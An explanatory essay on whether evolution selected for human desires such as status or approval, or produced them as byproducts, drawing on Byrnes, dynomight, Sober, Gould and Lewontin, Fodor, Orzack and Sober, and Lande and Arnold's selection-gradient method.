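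People use general learning to find out what brings the reward. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans learns to wear them, and in another crowd the same teenager would learn to skateboard or to do rigorous philosophy. One reliable way to get the reward is to be someone whom others are generally happy to see, and outsiders call this pursuit "prestige-seeking". In an earlier essay, *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes proposed an innate drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared. He now thinks that the first is one effect of Approval Reward and needs no dedicated drive.

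The mechanism also applies to Tyre's internet forums. Byrnes thinks that the reward first depends on meeting people in person, and that the brain then generalizes it to similar situations, including online and imagined ones. This is possible because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share the idea of being happy, so a genome that can build a reaction to one's own feelings can use that idea to build a reaction to other people's. Byrnes says the mechanism works for certain social things but not for arbitrary concepts. It could not work for inclusive genetic fitness, which can't be observed until after a person dies. If he is right, the success with status is weak evidence about the range of goals that selection could instil.

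All of this is speculative. Byrnes places the mechanism in small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but as far as he knows, nobody has found the ones that would distinguish friends from enemies. He also concedes that a rival theory, in which prestige is always the real goal, predicts roughly the same behaviour.

Some of Byrnes's own examples seem to separate approval from status. He describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The adult watches, saying before and after that he doesn't care, and the boy still ends up beaming. The boy has gained no standing with the adult, but he assumes that anyone watching must feel the way he would. Powerful people surround themselves with flunkies, whose praise is pleasant but does little to raise a powerful person's rank. Byrnes also mentions that everyone might become addicted to flattering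 digital companions. Someone who wanted status itself should find such a companion useless, because its compliments don't change what other people think. If most people preferred it to human company anyway, the desire for status would start to look like the taste for sugar, a drive that stayed close to its original function only until people could manufacture a substitute.

In Byrnes's account, evolution supplies a reward and learning supplies the goals, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Tyre's original one. But part of Tyre's restatement still holds. Another person's good opinion is very different from a taste or a body shape, and if Byrnes is right, an innate reaction to it can produce plans that last most of a lifetime.

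### Seven subgoals and some invented scores

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight extends Tyre's idea from status to a longer list of drives. In dynomight's account, evolution had two tasks, to break reproductive fitness down into simpler subgoals and to get people to pursue them. A subgoal qualifies for the list only if it is durable and was strongly connected with reproduction in the ancestral environment, so watching short videos on a phone does not qualify, however devoted people are to it.

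The list comes from a 2010 model by the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues. Dynomight scored each subgoal from 0 (modern people ignore it) to 10 (they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did), and says the numbers are made up.

| Subgoal | Score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate physical needs | 9.5 | People still avoid starving and freezing, but many eat badly |
| Self-protection | 9 | People fear violence and drowning, but could do more about traffic accidents |
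| Affiliation | 6 | Most adults could make more friends and don't, partly because of substitutes such as television |
| Status and esteem | 10 | People seem to have lost no interest in it |
| Finding mates | 8 | Interest remains very high despite technological substitutes |
| Keeping mates | 8 | Divorce has declined since the 1980s, but the comparison with tribal life is very uncertain |
| Parenting | 7 | Fertility is falling, but many people go to great lengths to have children |

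The average is 8.2. Dynomight mainly concludes that evolution did well at getting people to pursue the subgoals but failed at breaking fitness down into them, because in modern conditions the subgoals no longer add up to fitness. The main evidence is that people neglect sperm and egg donation. A person can do well at all seven subgoals without ever considering it.

Dynomight also gives the argument against this conclusion. Donation may be an edge case, and birth rates may be falling mainly because people don't care enough about parenting, which would mean that a subgoal has failed. A high score for parenting is also not due to genes alone, because many parents raise their children to want children, and birth rates would surely be lower without that teaching.

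The division is more useful than the scores. Dynomight gives only status a perfect score, and the explanation begins "I'm not sure why". Nobody has measured how badly foragers fifty thousand years ago wanted to be admired, so there is no baseline for saying that the desire is undiminished. Dynomight also treats these unplanned successes as evidence of what evolution could have done on purpose. This raises the question of whether it matters that nobody named the goals beforehand.

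### Did status bring more children?

Researchers can at least investigate the effect of status on reproduction, which Dynomight's entry rule depends on. If status had no effect among people without modern contraception, selection would have been unlikely to favour wanting it. Anthropologists have data on this, at least for men. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 statistical associations from 46 earlier studies. The studies measured status by physical size and strength, hunting ability, wealth or political influence. They measured reproduction by the number of children born or surviving, the death rate of children, success in finding mates, or qualities of the wife such as her age and productivity.

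The overall association between men's status and reproduction was positive but small, at 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31). The same kind of analysis gave 0.80 for male rank and mating success in other primates. These figures are correlations on Fisher's Z scale, which barely changes small values but stretches large ones, so the primate figure corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. Treated as a single correlation, the human figure would mean that differences in status account for less than 4% of the differences in men's reproduction, compared with about 44% for mating success in the other primates.

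A weak effect can still matter over evolutionary time. In the simple kind of calculation used for the dark and pale moths, a variant whose carriers leave 1% more offspring than everyone else goes from 1% of the population to 99% in roughly 920 generations.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi mainly tested whether status began to matter only with farming, since many foraging societies are fairly egalitarian. They found no sign of this. The effect was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who tend garden plots and 0.18 among farmers with ploughs. It was 0.29 among herders, but only 15 of the results came from them, and the difference was not significant. Marriage customs mattered more. The effect on the number of surviving children, the measure closest to fitness, was about 0.30 in societies where some men have several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones. The foraging result is the most relevant to Tyre's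 argument, because people lived by foraging for most of human history. But it is imperfect evidence about the distant past, since modern foragers often live in marginal habitats and may be more egalitarian than their predecessors.

The data leave out women. Most of the measures capture traits that tend to bring status, such as height or skill with a bow, and only political influence comes close to measuring status itself. Von Rueden and Jaeggi add that the family lines of high-status men need not have prospered over many generations. Everyone may have inherited much the same psychology, including a tendency to adjust their ambitions to how strong or clever they are.

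In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly people defer to someone whom others already defer to. In an online experiment, 800 participants in groups of ten looked at 80 coloured dots for one second and judged whether more of them were blue or yellow. In 40 of the 50 rounds, they then had to copy a group member's answer. They could see how accurate each person had recently been and how often the group had copied that person so far, which was the measure of prestige.

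The researchers summarized the effect of prestige with an exponent *s*, making a person's share of prestige-based influence proportional to their prestige raised to the power *s*. At *s* = 1, someone copied twice as often as another person gets twice the weight. The participants' value was 2.76, which gives that person nearly seven times the weight.

Morgan and colleagues then let the exponent evolve in a simulation. In each generation, 2,000 simulated individuals in groups of 20 chose whom to copy, and those who had copied more capable individuals left more offspring. After 5,000 generations the exponent had settled at around 3, close to the human value. The simulation also unexpectedly predicted that the exponent would rise somewhat when people have better information about accuracy, and a reanalysis of the experiment confirmed this. But the simulated individuals always gave prestige more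 weight than accuracy, while the human participants relied more on accuracy whenever they could see at least three past rounds. The researchers suggest that real people have learned that prestige can depend on irrelevant things, which could not happen in the simulation.

This is good evidence that selection could have shaped how people respond to prestige, but responding to prestige is different from wanting it. Individuals in the simulation gained offspring by choosing well whom to copy but gained nothing from being copied, so a desire for status could not have evolved there. The simulation does suggest why the desire might be an advantage in a real group, where admirers have more to offer than their attention. The paper cites work on the Tsimané of Bolivia, among whom prestigious men had more allies, married earlier and had more children.

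The prestigious men who had more children may have gained their prestige because they wanted it, or because they were strong and hunted well. In the second case, they could have had the extra children without caring what anyone thought of them. To find out whether the desire itself made a difference, researchers would have to compare the number of surviving children among people of equal strength, skill and wealth who differed in how much they wanted to be admired.

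## Was the goal selected for, or did it come along with something else?

In a hypothetical band of foragers, one gene both sharpens people's hearing and gives them a love of music. Carriers hear leopards sooner, so more of their children grow up, and after many generations everyone in the region loves music. The love of music spread by natural selection, but it never helped anyone survive or reproduce. A visitor who saw how much these people cared about music would be wrong to conclude that evolution had favoured caring about it.

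Anyone who infers from an agent's goal that its training works well assumes that the agent has the goal because training favoured it. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what this kind of claim means and how often it is true.

### Balls that fall by size

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, explains the difference with a children's toy. The toy is a container with several disks stacked inside, each with smaller holes than the one above. It holds large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. If a child gathers all the balls at the top and shakes the toy, the red ones stay there, the yellow ones get partway down and the green ones reach the bottom. Every ball at the bottom is both small and green, but it got there only because it is small. A small red ball would also have reached the bottom, but a large green one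 would not.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than those with the alternatives present in the population. There is selection *of* a trait when individuals who have it are fitter on average than individuals who lack it, whether or not the trait is the cause. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises. If only some animals in a population had hearts, those animals would leave more offspring, so there would be selection *of* both pumping and thumping, but selection *for* pumping only. Biologists have long known that a trait can spread this way when one gene has several effects, as in the music example, or when a useless gene sits close to a useful one on a chromosome and spreads along with it.

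A researcher who knows only that there was selection *of* a goal can infer that individuals with the goal did better than those without it, but not that the goal itself helped. They can also expect the goal to spread for as long as children inherit it along with whatever was helping. Selection *for* the goal does mean that it helped, but only in that population and environment, and compared with the alternatives that existed. A desire for sweet food could do better than indifference to sweetness without being the best desire an animal could have. Neither kind of selection implies that evolution could have produced some other goal on demand.

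Sober defines a trait as an adaptation for doing something if it evolved because selection favored it for doing that thing. Because this definition depends on the trait's past, the taste for sugar can be an adaptation for getting calories even where it now only harms people. A trait that has only just become useful is not an adaptation for its new use.

### The spandrels of San Marco

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the biologist Richard Lewontin thought that their colleagues often ignored the difference between what a trait does now and why it exists. Their paper *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979) begins with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on round arches. Between the arches are four tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels. According to Gould and Lewontin, anyone who mounts a dome on round arches gets spandrels, and the artists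 made good use of them. A mosaic in each one shows an evangelist and, below him, a man who represents a biblical river and pours water into the narrowest part of the triangle. The design fits so well that a visitor might think the spaces exist for the mosaics.

"Panglossian" refers to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that noses exist to carry spectacles. Gould and Lewontin accuse biologists of a similar habit, which they call the adaptationist programme, of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each one as the best design for some purpose. If a trait turns out to be less than ideal, the biologist calls it a compromise with the needs of other traits, so selection still explains everything. One of their examples is a museum label which suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help itself get up. They don't doubt that the animal used these legs for something.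 But its ancestors had longer ones, and the legs may have shrunk as a side effect of the growth that enlarged the head and hind legs, in which case no use of the front legs would explain their size.

Gould and Lewontin list five kinds of alternative to the usual adaptive explanation of bodies and behaviour. Goals could arise in similar ways.

| Alternative | Example from biology | A parallel for goals |
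|---|---|---|
| Chance, with no selection | A gene variant becomes universal in a small, isolated population | The few founders of a tribe happen to share a desire |
| Selection on a different part | The front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* | The love of music spreads with sharp hearing |
| Selection without a better fit, or a good fit without selection | A gene doubles the number of eggs but the extra young die; corals grow into shapes that suit the local current | People learn to want whatever their neighbours reward |
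| Several equally good solutions | Snails on windy Caribbean coasts reach the same squat, thick, white shell through 12 combinations of growth patterns | Two peoples meet the same need by wanting different things |
| A new use for an existing part | Blushing, if it proves useful, depends on red blood but does not explain why blood is red | A desire that arose for one reason later helps in another way |

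Chance can also eliminate useful traits before they spread. Gould and Lewontin point out that a new mutation with a reproductive advantage of *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of becoming established, so a mutation with a 1% advantage disappears about 98 times in 100. Even if a certain desire would have helped our ancestors, then, it need not have evolved.

Gould and Lewontin's best-known complaint is that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists replace it with another and never suspect that the trait might not be *for* anything. For example, biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells made the shells stronger, and later proposed that the edges keep out large particles. Gould and Lewontin accept that the newer explanation may be right, but they object to how it was reached. They saw the same response when other researchers failed to repeat a study of jealousy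 in bluebirds. They argue that plausibility is not enough reason to accept an adaptive explanation, because people can always invent another plausible one.

### Replies to Gould and Lewontin

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended adaptationism in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), disputed the example. A dome on four arches leaves gaps at the corners that builders have to fill, but they can do so in several ways, and the smooth curved triangles at San Marco are only one of them. Dennett argued that the builders chose this shape because it gives artists a good surface for mosaics. If so, the mosaics help explain why San Marco has these spandrels.

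Dennett also defended working out what a structure is for by studying how it is built, as an engineer might with a competitor's machine. In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor quotes Dennett's view that "you just can't do biology without doing reverse engineering" and replies that Aristotle and William Harvey did biology long before anyone had heard of natural selection. This is a good reply if reverse engineering means working out what a trait was selected for. But Harvey, who discovered how blood circulates, studied what the heart does, which is reverse engineering in a looser sense. Questions like his are indispensable, but they are about a trait's present use, so answering them doesn't establish how the trait arose.

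Replacing a failed adaptive story with another can be reasonable. A detective who clears one suspect normally looks for another before concluding that the death was an accident. This is a mistake only if no evidence could ever persuade the detective that the death was an accident. Specific adaptive stories can also be refuted quickly. Gould and Lewontin retell an anecdote in which the philosopher Herbert Spencer told Francis Galton that the ridges on fingertips protect the delicate sweat gland openings that lie between them. Galton answered that the openings are on top of the ridges.

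The claim that a goal came along with something else is also speculation until someone identifies the other thing and explains the connection. The music example works only because one gene is known to have both effects. If we knew only that good listeners tend to love music, we couldn't tell whether the love of music was a byproduct of sharp hearing or had helped people directly, for example by bringing groups together.

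### A new use for an old trait

In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould later asked whether his own foot is an adaptation just because it works well. He said strict Darwinians use that word for both the working structure and the process that leads to it, because they think no other process could produce such a structure. *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) had already proposed separate words. An *adaptation* is a feature that selection built for its current role, and an *exaptation* is a feature that is useful now but arose for another role, or for none.

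Their clearest example comes from Darwin. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, which lets the skull squeeze through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, also have unfused skulls. So Darwin inferred that skulls are unfused because of the way they grow, and that mammals later benefited from this. Gould and Vrba also use a scenario, without vouching for it, in which feathers first kept dinosaurs warm, then helped them catch insects, and only later made flight possible.

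Gould and Vrba also discuss spotted hyenas, whose females have genitals that look almost exactly like males'. Hyenas inspect one another's genitals when they meet, and a leading expert on the species concluded that the female form had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggest that selection may instead have favoured large, dominant females with high levels of male hormones, and that these hormones produced the genitals as a side effect. In 1979, researchers found that male and female spotted hyenas had similar hormone levels. In the two related species they examined, females had much lower levels than males, did not dominate them and lacked the unusual genitals. Gould and Vrba do not claim that this proves their explanation, because high hormone levels could themselves have evolved for producing genitals that were useful in greetings.

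Some biologists consider the term "exaptation" unnecessary. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) uses the example of penguins, which swim with wings inherited from flying birds. The earliest known penguins already swam and couldn't fly, but their wings were less modified for swimming than those of later penguins. Selection therefore shaped the wings for swimming, just as it shapes other older structures for new roles. Gould and Vrba had already said that an exaptation usually acquires further adaptations after its role changes. They were mainly interested in features that started as byproducts, and said they would not have written their paper if every exaptation had once been an adaptation for something else.

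Gould and Vrba think that most of what the brain now does to help people survive is exaptation, meaning that it wasn't selected for its current use. They reason that an organ complex enough to do one set of tasks can also do many others. They offer no count to support "most", but the possibility is a reason not to infer that a goal was selected for just because it is useful today.

### Two traits that always occur together

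If every small ball is green, a record of which balls reached the bottom cannot show whether size or colour got them there. Fodor draws a stronger conclusion about nature. He compares natural selection with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that sell best also have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price. What makes this true is her intention, because if short-rooted zinnias sold better, she would choose those. Natural selection has no intentions. His argument, which he later developed in a book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, runs roughly as follows:

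1. If there is selection for one trait but not for another that always accompanies it, there must be a fact about which would spread if they were separated.
2. Only a selector's intentions, or laws about which traits win, could make such a fact true.
3. Natural selection has no intentions.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else in the situation. For example, being large helps some animals and harms others.
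5. So there is no fact about which of the two traits selection was for.

Fodor applies this to goals directly. Genes have no preferences that could settle whether selection favours creatures that really care about their children or creatures that care only about spreading their genes.

Sober answers that selection for a trait depends only on what causes what. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient did it by trying each one alone. In principle, a biologist could do the same with hearts by muffling the sound in some animals and stopping the pumping in others. Geneticists can do it with two genes that always occur together in the wild by disabling first one, then the other, and then both. Although the experimenters have intentions, the causes they discover existed before the experiments.

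Sober also disputes the claim about laws. The pull of gravity on the Earth depends on the mass and position of every other object, yet there are laws of gravity. Biology has similar generalizations, which biologists usually call models. One of them, from the statistician R. A. Fisher, applies to populations that mate at random and in which sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If males outnumber females, there will be selection for producing daughters. Suppose 60 males and 40 females have 120 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so the average male has two children and the average female has three. Parents who produced daughters will therefore have more grandchildren.

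Fodor undermines his own second premise when he discusses the toy. He concedes that it sorts by size rather than colour because of how it is built. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature couldn't also determine which trait is selected for. If a leopard catches the people who don't hear it coming, then the way leopards hunt makes it true that hearing mattered and loving music didn't. This requires neither an intention nor a general law about hearing. Fodor has since denied that the book rejects facts of this kind, and says its main claim is that there can be no *theory* about them. That is a much smaller claim, and Fisher's model is evidence against it.

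Another objection is that the toy's purpose is ambiguous. A cook who sifts flour wants what falls through the sieve, but someone panning for gold wants what stays behind, so the toy could be selecting for small balls or large ones. Sober replies that people can choose either description, but the selection is for size and not colour in both cases. In nature there is no such choice, because selection favours whatever improves survival and reproduction. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, thinks the real problem is that balls do not reproduce. Luque imagines ten birds that arrive on an island with plenty of food, two of which digest food twice as fast and so have more time to breed. Their genes spread faster than the others' even though every bird survives and has young. A sieve that lets everything through is a bad model of this, but Sober's definition still covers it, because fast digestion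 causes the extra offspring.

Sober's answer leaves a further difficulty with goals. Pumping and thumping occur in the same heart, but two goals can belong to different individuals. Suppose some ancestral parents cared about their children, others cared only about spreading their genes, and both kinds behaved identically in every situation they faced. Both would have left equally many descendants. There would have been selection for each goal over indifference, but not for either over the other, and a complete list of causes would not change that. Chance, or the amount of brain tissue each goal requires, would have decided which became common. Likewise, in the mazes where every door is red, the reward cannot explain why an agent ended up wanting doors rather than red things.

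### What the frog is snapping at

Leopard frogs flick out their tongues at small dark things that move past them. They can't tell a fly from a bee or a pellet, but where they evolved, enough of these things were flies. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) discusses a long dispute over what this reflex was selected to detect. The candidates include small dark moving things, flies and food. Philosophers care because some of them hold that a mental state represents whatever its underlying mechanism evolved to detect.

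Several philosophers have tried to settle the matter by imagining cases where these properties did not occur together. If the dark specks had been pellets, frogs would not have evolved the reflex, and if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. They concluded that selection was for catching flies, and that the dark specks were only a way to find them. Other philosophers used the same reasoning to conclude that selection was for catching food, because if flies had not been nutritious, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that was.

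The philosophers Goode and Griffiths objected that this reasoning can go one step further. If flies had not increased the frogs' fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch something that did. By that reasoning, the frog must represent "a fitness-enhancing thing", and so must every other animal. Goode and Griffiths concluded that the method wrongly treats descriptions at different levels as competitors. A polar bear's thick coat is both warm and heavy, and a biologist can ask which of these selection favoured. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured the coat for being warm or for enhancing fitness, because being warm is how the coat enhanced fitness. Similarly, a neuroscientist can describe the frog's target as dark specks, an ecologist as flies and a population geneticist as something that enhances fitness, and all three can be right.

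Artiga thinks that "levels" is the wrong explanation. Red and coloured are properties at different levels because nothing can be red without being coloured. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, as in a hot country, and a fly can fail to be nutritious. These properties are separate, so we can ask what would happen if one were present without the other. Artiga thinks the question still doesn't help, because Sober's test separates causes from things that merely accompany them, and all the candidates for what the frog represents were causes. If flies had not been dark and moving, or had not been food, the frogs would probably have starved or evolved a different visual system. Artiga also finds it implausible that what a frog represents today could depend on whether some other nutritious animal would have been too hard to catch.

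Artiga concludes that what the frog represents is still unsolved, but the history is fairly clear. Snapping at dark specks caught flies, the flies fed the frogs, and well-fed frogs bred. Descriptions of different links in such a chain are compatible. They conflict when one credits something that didn't contribute to the animal's success, like the weight of the bear's coat. But a correct history doesn't determine what the animal will do in a new place. Flies were as much a part of the frogs' past as dark specks, yet a frog surrounded by moving pellets will snap at them.

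### Selected for status, approval or fitness?

"People evolved to increase their fitness" is compatible with any account of what people want. Selection favours traits only for their effect on reproduction, so the statement is as uninformative as saying that the frog looks for fitness-enhancing things. It doesn't conflict with the claim that people seek status, unless it means that people have fitness as a goal.

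"For status" and "for approval" can both be true if they describe benefits, but they are rivals if they describe the desire that selection favoured. People who won approval gained standing, which brought them allies and mates, and so more children. But a brain that wants a high position works differently from one that reacts to other people's pleasure, as in Steven Byrnes's account, and the two would respond differently to a flattering machine. Eli Tyre's argument that evolution can instil an abstract goal needs something like the first kind of brain. If Byrnes is right, though, the reaction to approval may be an adaptation for gaining status, just as the frog's reaction to dark specks is an adaptation for catching flies. The reaction would then have been useful because it brought status, without anyone having to want status itself.

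Selection may also have favoured neither desire in adults. Babies depend on adults who enjoy looking after them, so selection may have favoured babies who were pleased by a parent's smile. If that reaction lasted into adulthood and extended to other people, the adult wish to impress colleagues would have begun as a byproduct. This is speculation, but the data on men's status and reproduction do not rule it out, since they are evidence only of selection *of* status. If the wish later helped adults gain allies and mates, it would be an exaptation, and those benefits would not explain how people came to have it.

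## How can a selected trait be told from a byproduct?

In 1976 the zoologist David Barash published a study of jealousy in mountain bluebirds. At each of two nests, he placed a stuffed male nearby while the resident male was away looking for food, then counted the returning male's aggressive approaches to the dummy and to his own mate. He did this three times at ten-day intervals, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the males were very aggressive towards the dummy and less so, though still substantially, towards their mates. In the later trials they bothered the dummy less and less, and they almost stopped attacking their mates.

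Barash explained this by natural selection. A male who finds a rival beside his mate before she lays may end up raising another male's young. Once the eggs are in the nest, that danger has passed, so selection should have favoured males who are jealous early and relaxed later.

Gould and Lewontin pointed out another explanation, which Barash had dismissed without testing. A male who sees the same stuffed bird a second or third time may recognize it as a fake. They suggested showing the dummy for the first time to a male whose mate has already laid. He should stay calm if aggression depends on the risk of raising another male's young, but attack if bluebirds just get used to dummies. In Barash's design, the males tested later had all seen the dummy before, so watching a hundred nests in the same way would not have separated the two explanations.

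In 1978 Morton and colleagues repeated the study, with some changes, in the closely related eastern bluebird and found no such jealousy. Males did not attack their mates at any stage of nesting. Females attacked a stuffed female more than males attacked a stuffed male. Morton and colleagues suggested that unmated females might be scarce among eastern bluebirds and plentiful among mountain bluebirds, so that only mountain bluebird males could easily replace a mate they drove away. They added that any careful study would presumably give results consistent with evolutionary theory, and Gould and Lewontin responded by questioning the value of a theory that cannot fail.

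The repeat study used another species, so it does not refute Barash's counts. The idea about scarce females can also be tested, by counting the unmated birds. But neither team ran the comparison that would have shown whether the birds were jealous at all.

### Looking for selection first

Morton and colleagues took it for granted that some adaptive explanation was correct and looked for one that fitted. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three views that could lie behind this habit:

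- Empirical adaptationism is a claim about nature. Selection is so powerful, and so little constrained, that biologists can largely predict how traits evolve by considering selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism is a claim about what matters. The apparent design of living things is the central question of biology, and selection is the answer to it.
- Methodological adaptationism is advice. The best way to study an organism is to look for adaptation and good design.

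None of these views implies another. Godfrey-Smith reads the biologist Richard Dawkins as holding the second view without the first. Dawkins is untroubled by the theory that most molecular genetic change is random, because that theory was never meant to explain eyes or wings. Even if selection accounts for only 1% of the changes, those may be the 1% that Dawkins wants to understand. The biologist George Williams may have combined the views differently. He favoured explanations by selection but called adaptation a "special and onerous" concept, to be used only where the evidence requires it.

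The advice to look for selection first can be good even if selection explains rather few traits. Other influences, such as the way an embryo grows, are often hard to spot. If a biologist works out what selection alone would have produced, any difference from the actual animal is a clue about where to look next. But this works only if the biologist is willing to stop looking for an adaptation. Otherwise every study will end with one, and even many such studies will be no evidence that adaptations are common. Similarly, it is reasonable to begin by asking what the desire for status did for people's ancestors, provided that "nothing" remains a possible answer.

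In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick accepts that the three views are logically separate but doubts that anyone can justify them separately. In Novick's account, arguments for the empirical and methodological views depend on first deciding that adaptation is the question worth asking. That decision also affects what counts as a test.

### Does selection alone predict the trait?

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, proposed testing the empirical view one trait at a time. They began by separating three claims that biologists often run together:

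| Grade | Claim about a trait |
|---|---|
| U (ubiquitous) | Selection played some role in its evolution |
| I (important) | Selection was an important cause of its evolution |
| O (optimal) | Selection is a sufficient explanation, and the trait is the best of the locally available alternatives |

Each claim implies the ones above it. U can be true when I is false, because chance outweighs a weak advantage in a small population. The usual measure is 2Ns, where N is the effective size of the population and s is the advantage. With N = 500 and s = 0.00001, 2Ns is 0.01, far below 1. Selection is occurring, but a forecast that ignores it will be just as accurate.

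I can also be true when O is false. In parts of Africa, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant do better than people with two copies or none, because a single copy protects against malaria. Selection keeps the variant common. But two parents with one copy each will have some children with two copies and some with none, so the population can never consist entirely of the fittest type.

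To test O, a biologist builds a model in which selection is the only force, with no mutation, migration, chance or genetic obstacles. Orzack and Sober call this a "censored" model. If its predictions fit the observations so well that adding the other causes would not significantly improve the fit, selection is a sufficient explanation. The fit has to be numerical, and it has to hold for individuals as well as for the average. Suppose a model predicts that animals spend 60% of their time looking for food. A population in which 60% of the animals look for food all day and the rest never do has the right average, but no animal in it matches the prediction.

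In one study, a model of nesting in digger wasps passed both parts of the test in New Hampshire but failed in Michigan. A female can dig her own nest or enter one that another female has dug, and she makes about a dozen such choices in her six-week life. In New Hampshire, the predicted mix of digging and entering did not differ significantly from the observed mix, and the females did not differ significantly from one another. Studies of how many sons and daughters a parasitic wasp produces supported only I. Most of the 12 strains shifted their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but none matched the predicted numbers well, and the size of the mismatch varied among strains. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality*, Herre, Machado and West similarly found that a model of fig wasp sex ratios usually predicts the direction correctly but seldom the numbers.

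If biologists don't set a standard beforehand, they can disagree about whether a model fits the data. Orzack and Sober quote three verdicts on one set of wasp data. One book found that the data met the predictions with "incredible precision", another found a close match in a graph that left out some of the more deviant points, and a third author found "a great deal of scatter". Of the hundreds of studies they examined, only the two groups of wasp studies made it possible to tell O from I. They thought that 40 or 50 properly designed studies might be enough to judge whether selection alone explains most visible traits.

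Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected in 1996 that the procedure favours selection. As Godfrey-Smith explains, Orzack and Sober's main statement of the test counts a trait in favour of selection when a selection-only model predicts it well, even if a model containing only some other cause would have done equally well. This repeats the fault in the bluebird study. Orzack and Sober write elsewhere in their paper that a tie calls for more evidence, but they did not build this into the test. Godfrey-Smith would instead compare models of similar complexity, such as one that describes selection in detail and one that describes chance in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* notes that a model with more causes will usually fit the data better, whether or not the extra causes are real, a problem that Godfrey-Smith's comparison also avoids.

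Novick has a different complaint, which draws on work by the philosopher Mingjun Zhang. In one hypothetical case, a species is divided into small groups. By chance, one group becomes less fit for a time and thereby gains access to a much better trait, which selection then spreads to all the other groups. A model that includes only selection predicts the outcome correctly, although the trait could not have evolved without the chance drop in fitness. Such a model compares the variants that existed, but it cannot explain why others never appeared.

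That is a serious limit for goals. Even a goal that earned grade O would have outcompeted only the desires that some ancestor happened to have, so it would support the possibility claim much better than the targeting claim.

In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, Potochnik argues that biologists usually claim only that an optimality model correctly describes selection's part in shaping a trait, and seldom that selection was the only important influence. When a model is used this way, a good fit is evidence that the trait itself affected success, and so evidence that it is not just a byproduct.

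### Separating two correlated traits

An optimality model usually deals with one trait. If several traits vary together, a biologist needs to know which of them affected survival. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for this in 1983 that has been heavily used since. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, credits it with starting "a cottage industry" of field studies.

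The method uses two measures. A trait's selection differential is its average among the survivors minus its average before selection. This equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, so it measures selection *of* the trait. The selection gradient is the change in relative fitness that goes with a change in the trait when the other measured traits stay the same. It is meant to measure selection *for* the trait.

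Consider again the foragers who have keen hearing and love music. Suppose now that a researcher can score both traits in everyone, that each has a variance of 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.8. Hearing helps people survive, with a gradient of 0.5, and music makes no difference, so its gradient is 0. The differentials, S, are then:

S(hearing) = 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.5

S(music) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.4

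The survivors love music a good deal more than the original population did. But a researcher who has measured both traits can work backwards from the differentials to the gradients, β, by removing the part of each that is due to the other trait:

β(hearing) = (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.18 / 0.36 = 0.5

β(music) = (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0 / 0.36 = 0

Suppose that both traits have a heritability of 0.5, meaning that half of the variation in each comes from genetic differences that parents pass on, and that the genetic correlation between them is also 0.8. In the next generation, average hearing then rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average love of music rises by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

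| | Hearing | Love of music |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gradient | 0.5 | 0 |
| Selection differential | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Change in the next generation | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The useless trait evolves four fifths as fast as the useful one.

The method fails if nobody measured the trait that mattered. Suppose the researcher never thought to test people's hearing. With love of music as the only trait, its gradient comes out as 0.4, and it appears to help people survive. The researcher can multiply 0.4 by the heritability of 0.5, predict that love of music will rise by 0.2, and be exactly right, so successful forecasts in the same population would never expose the mistake. It would show up only where the two traits were less closely correlated. If they were uncorrelated, the researcher would still predict a rise of 0.2, but love of music would not rise.

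CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* describes the finches of Daphne Major, an island in the Galápagos, where most of the birds died in a drought in 1977. The birds ate the small seeds first and then had to crack large ones. The survivors had longer and deeper beaks, but selection gradients, which separate the effects of the measured traits, showed selection for depth and body weight, with no evidence of selection for length. Some unmeasured trait could still have been responsible, but selection for depth is a convincing explanation because separate evidence shows that birds with deeper beaks can crack larger seeds.

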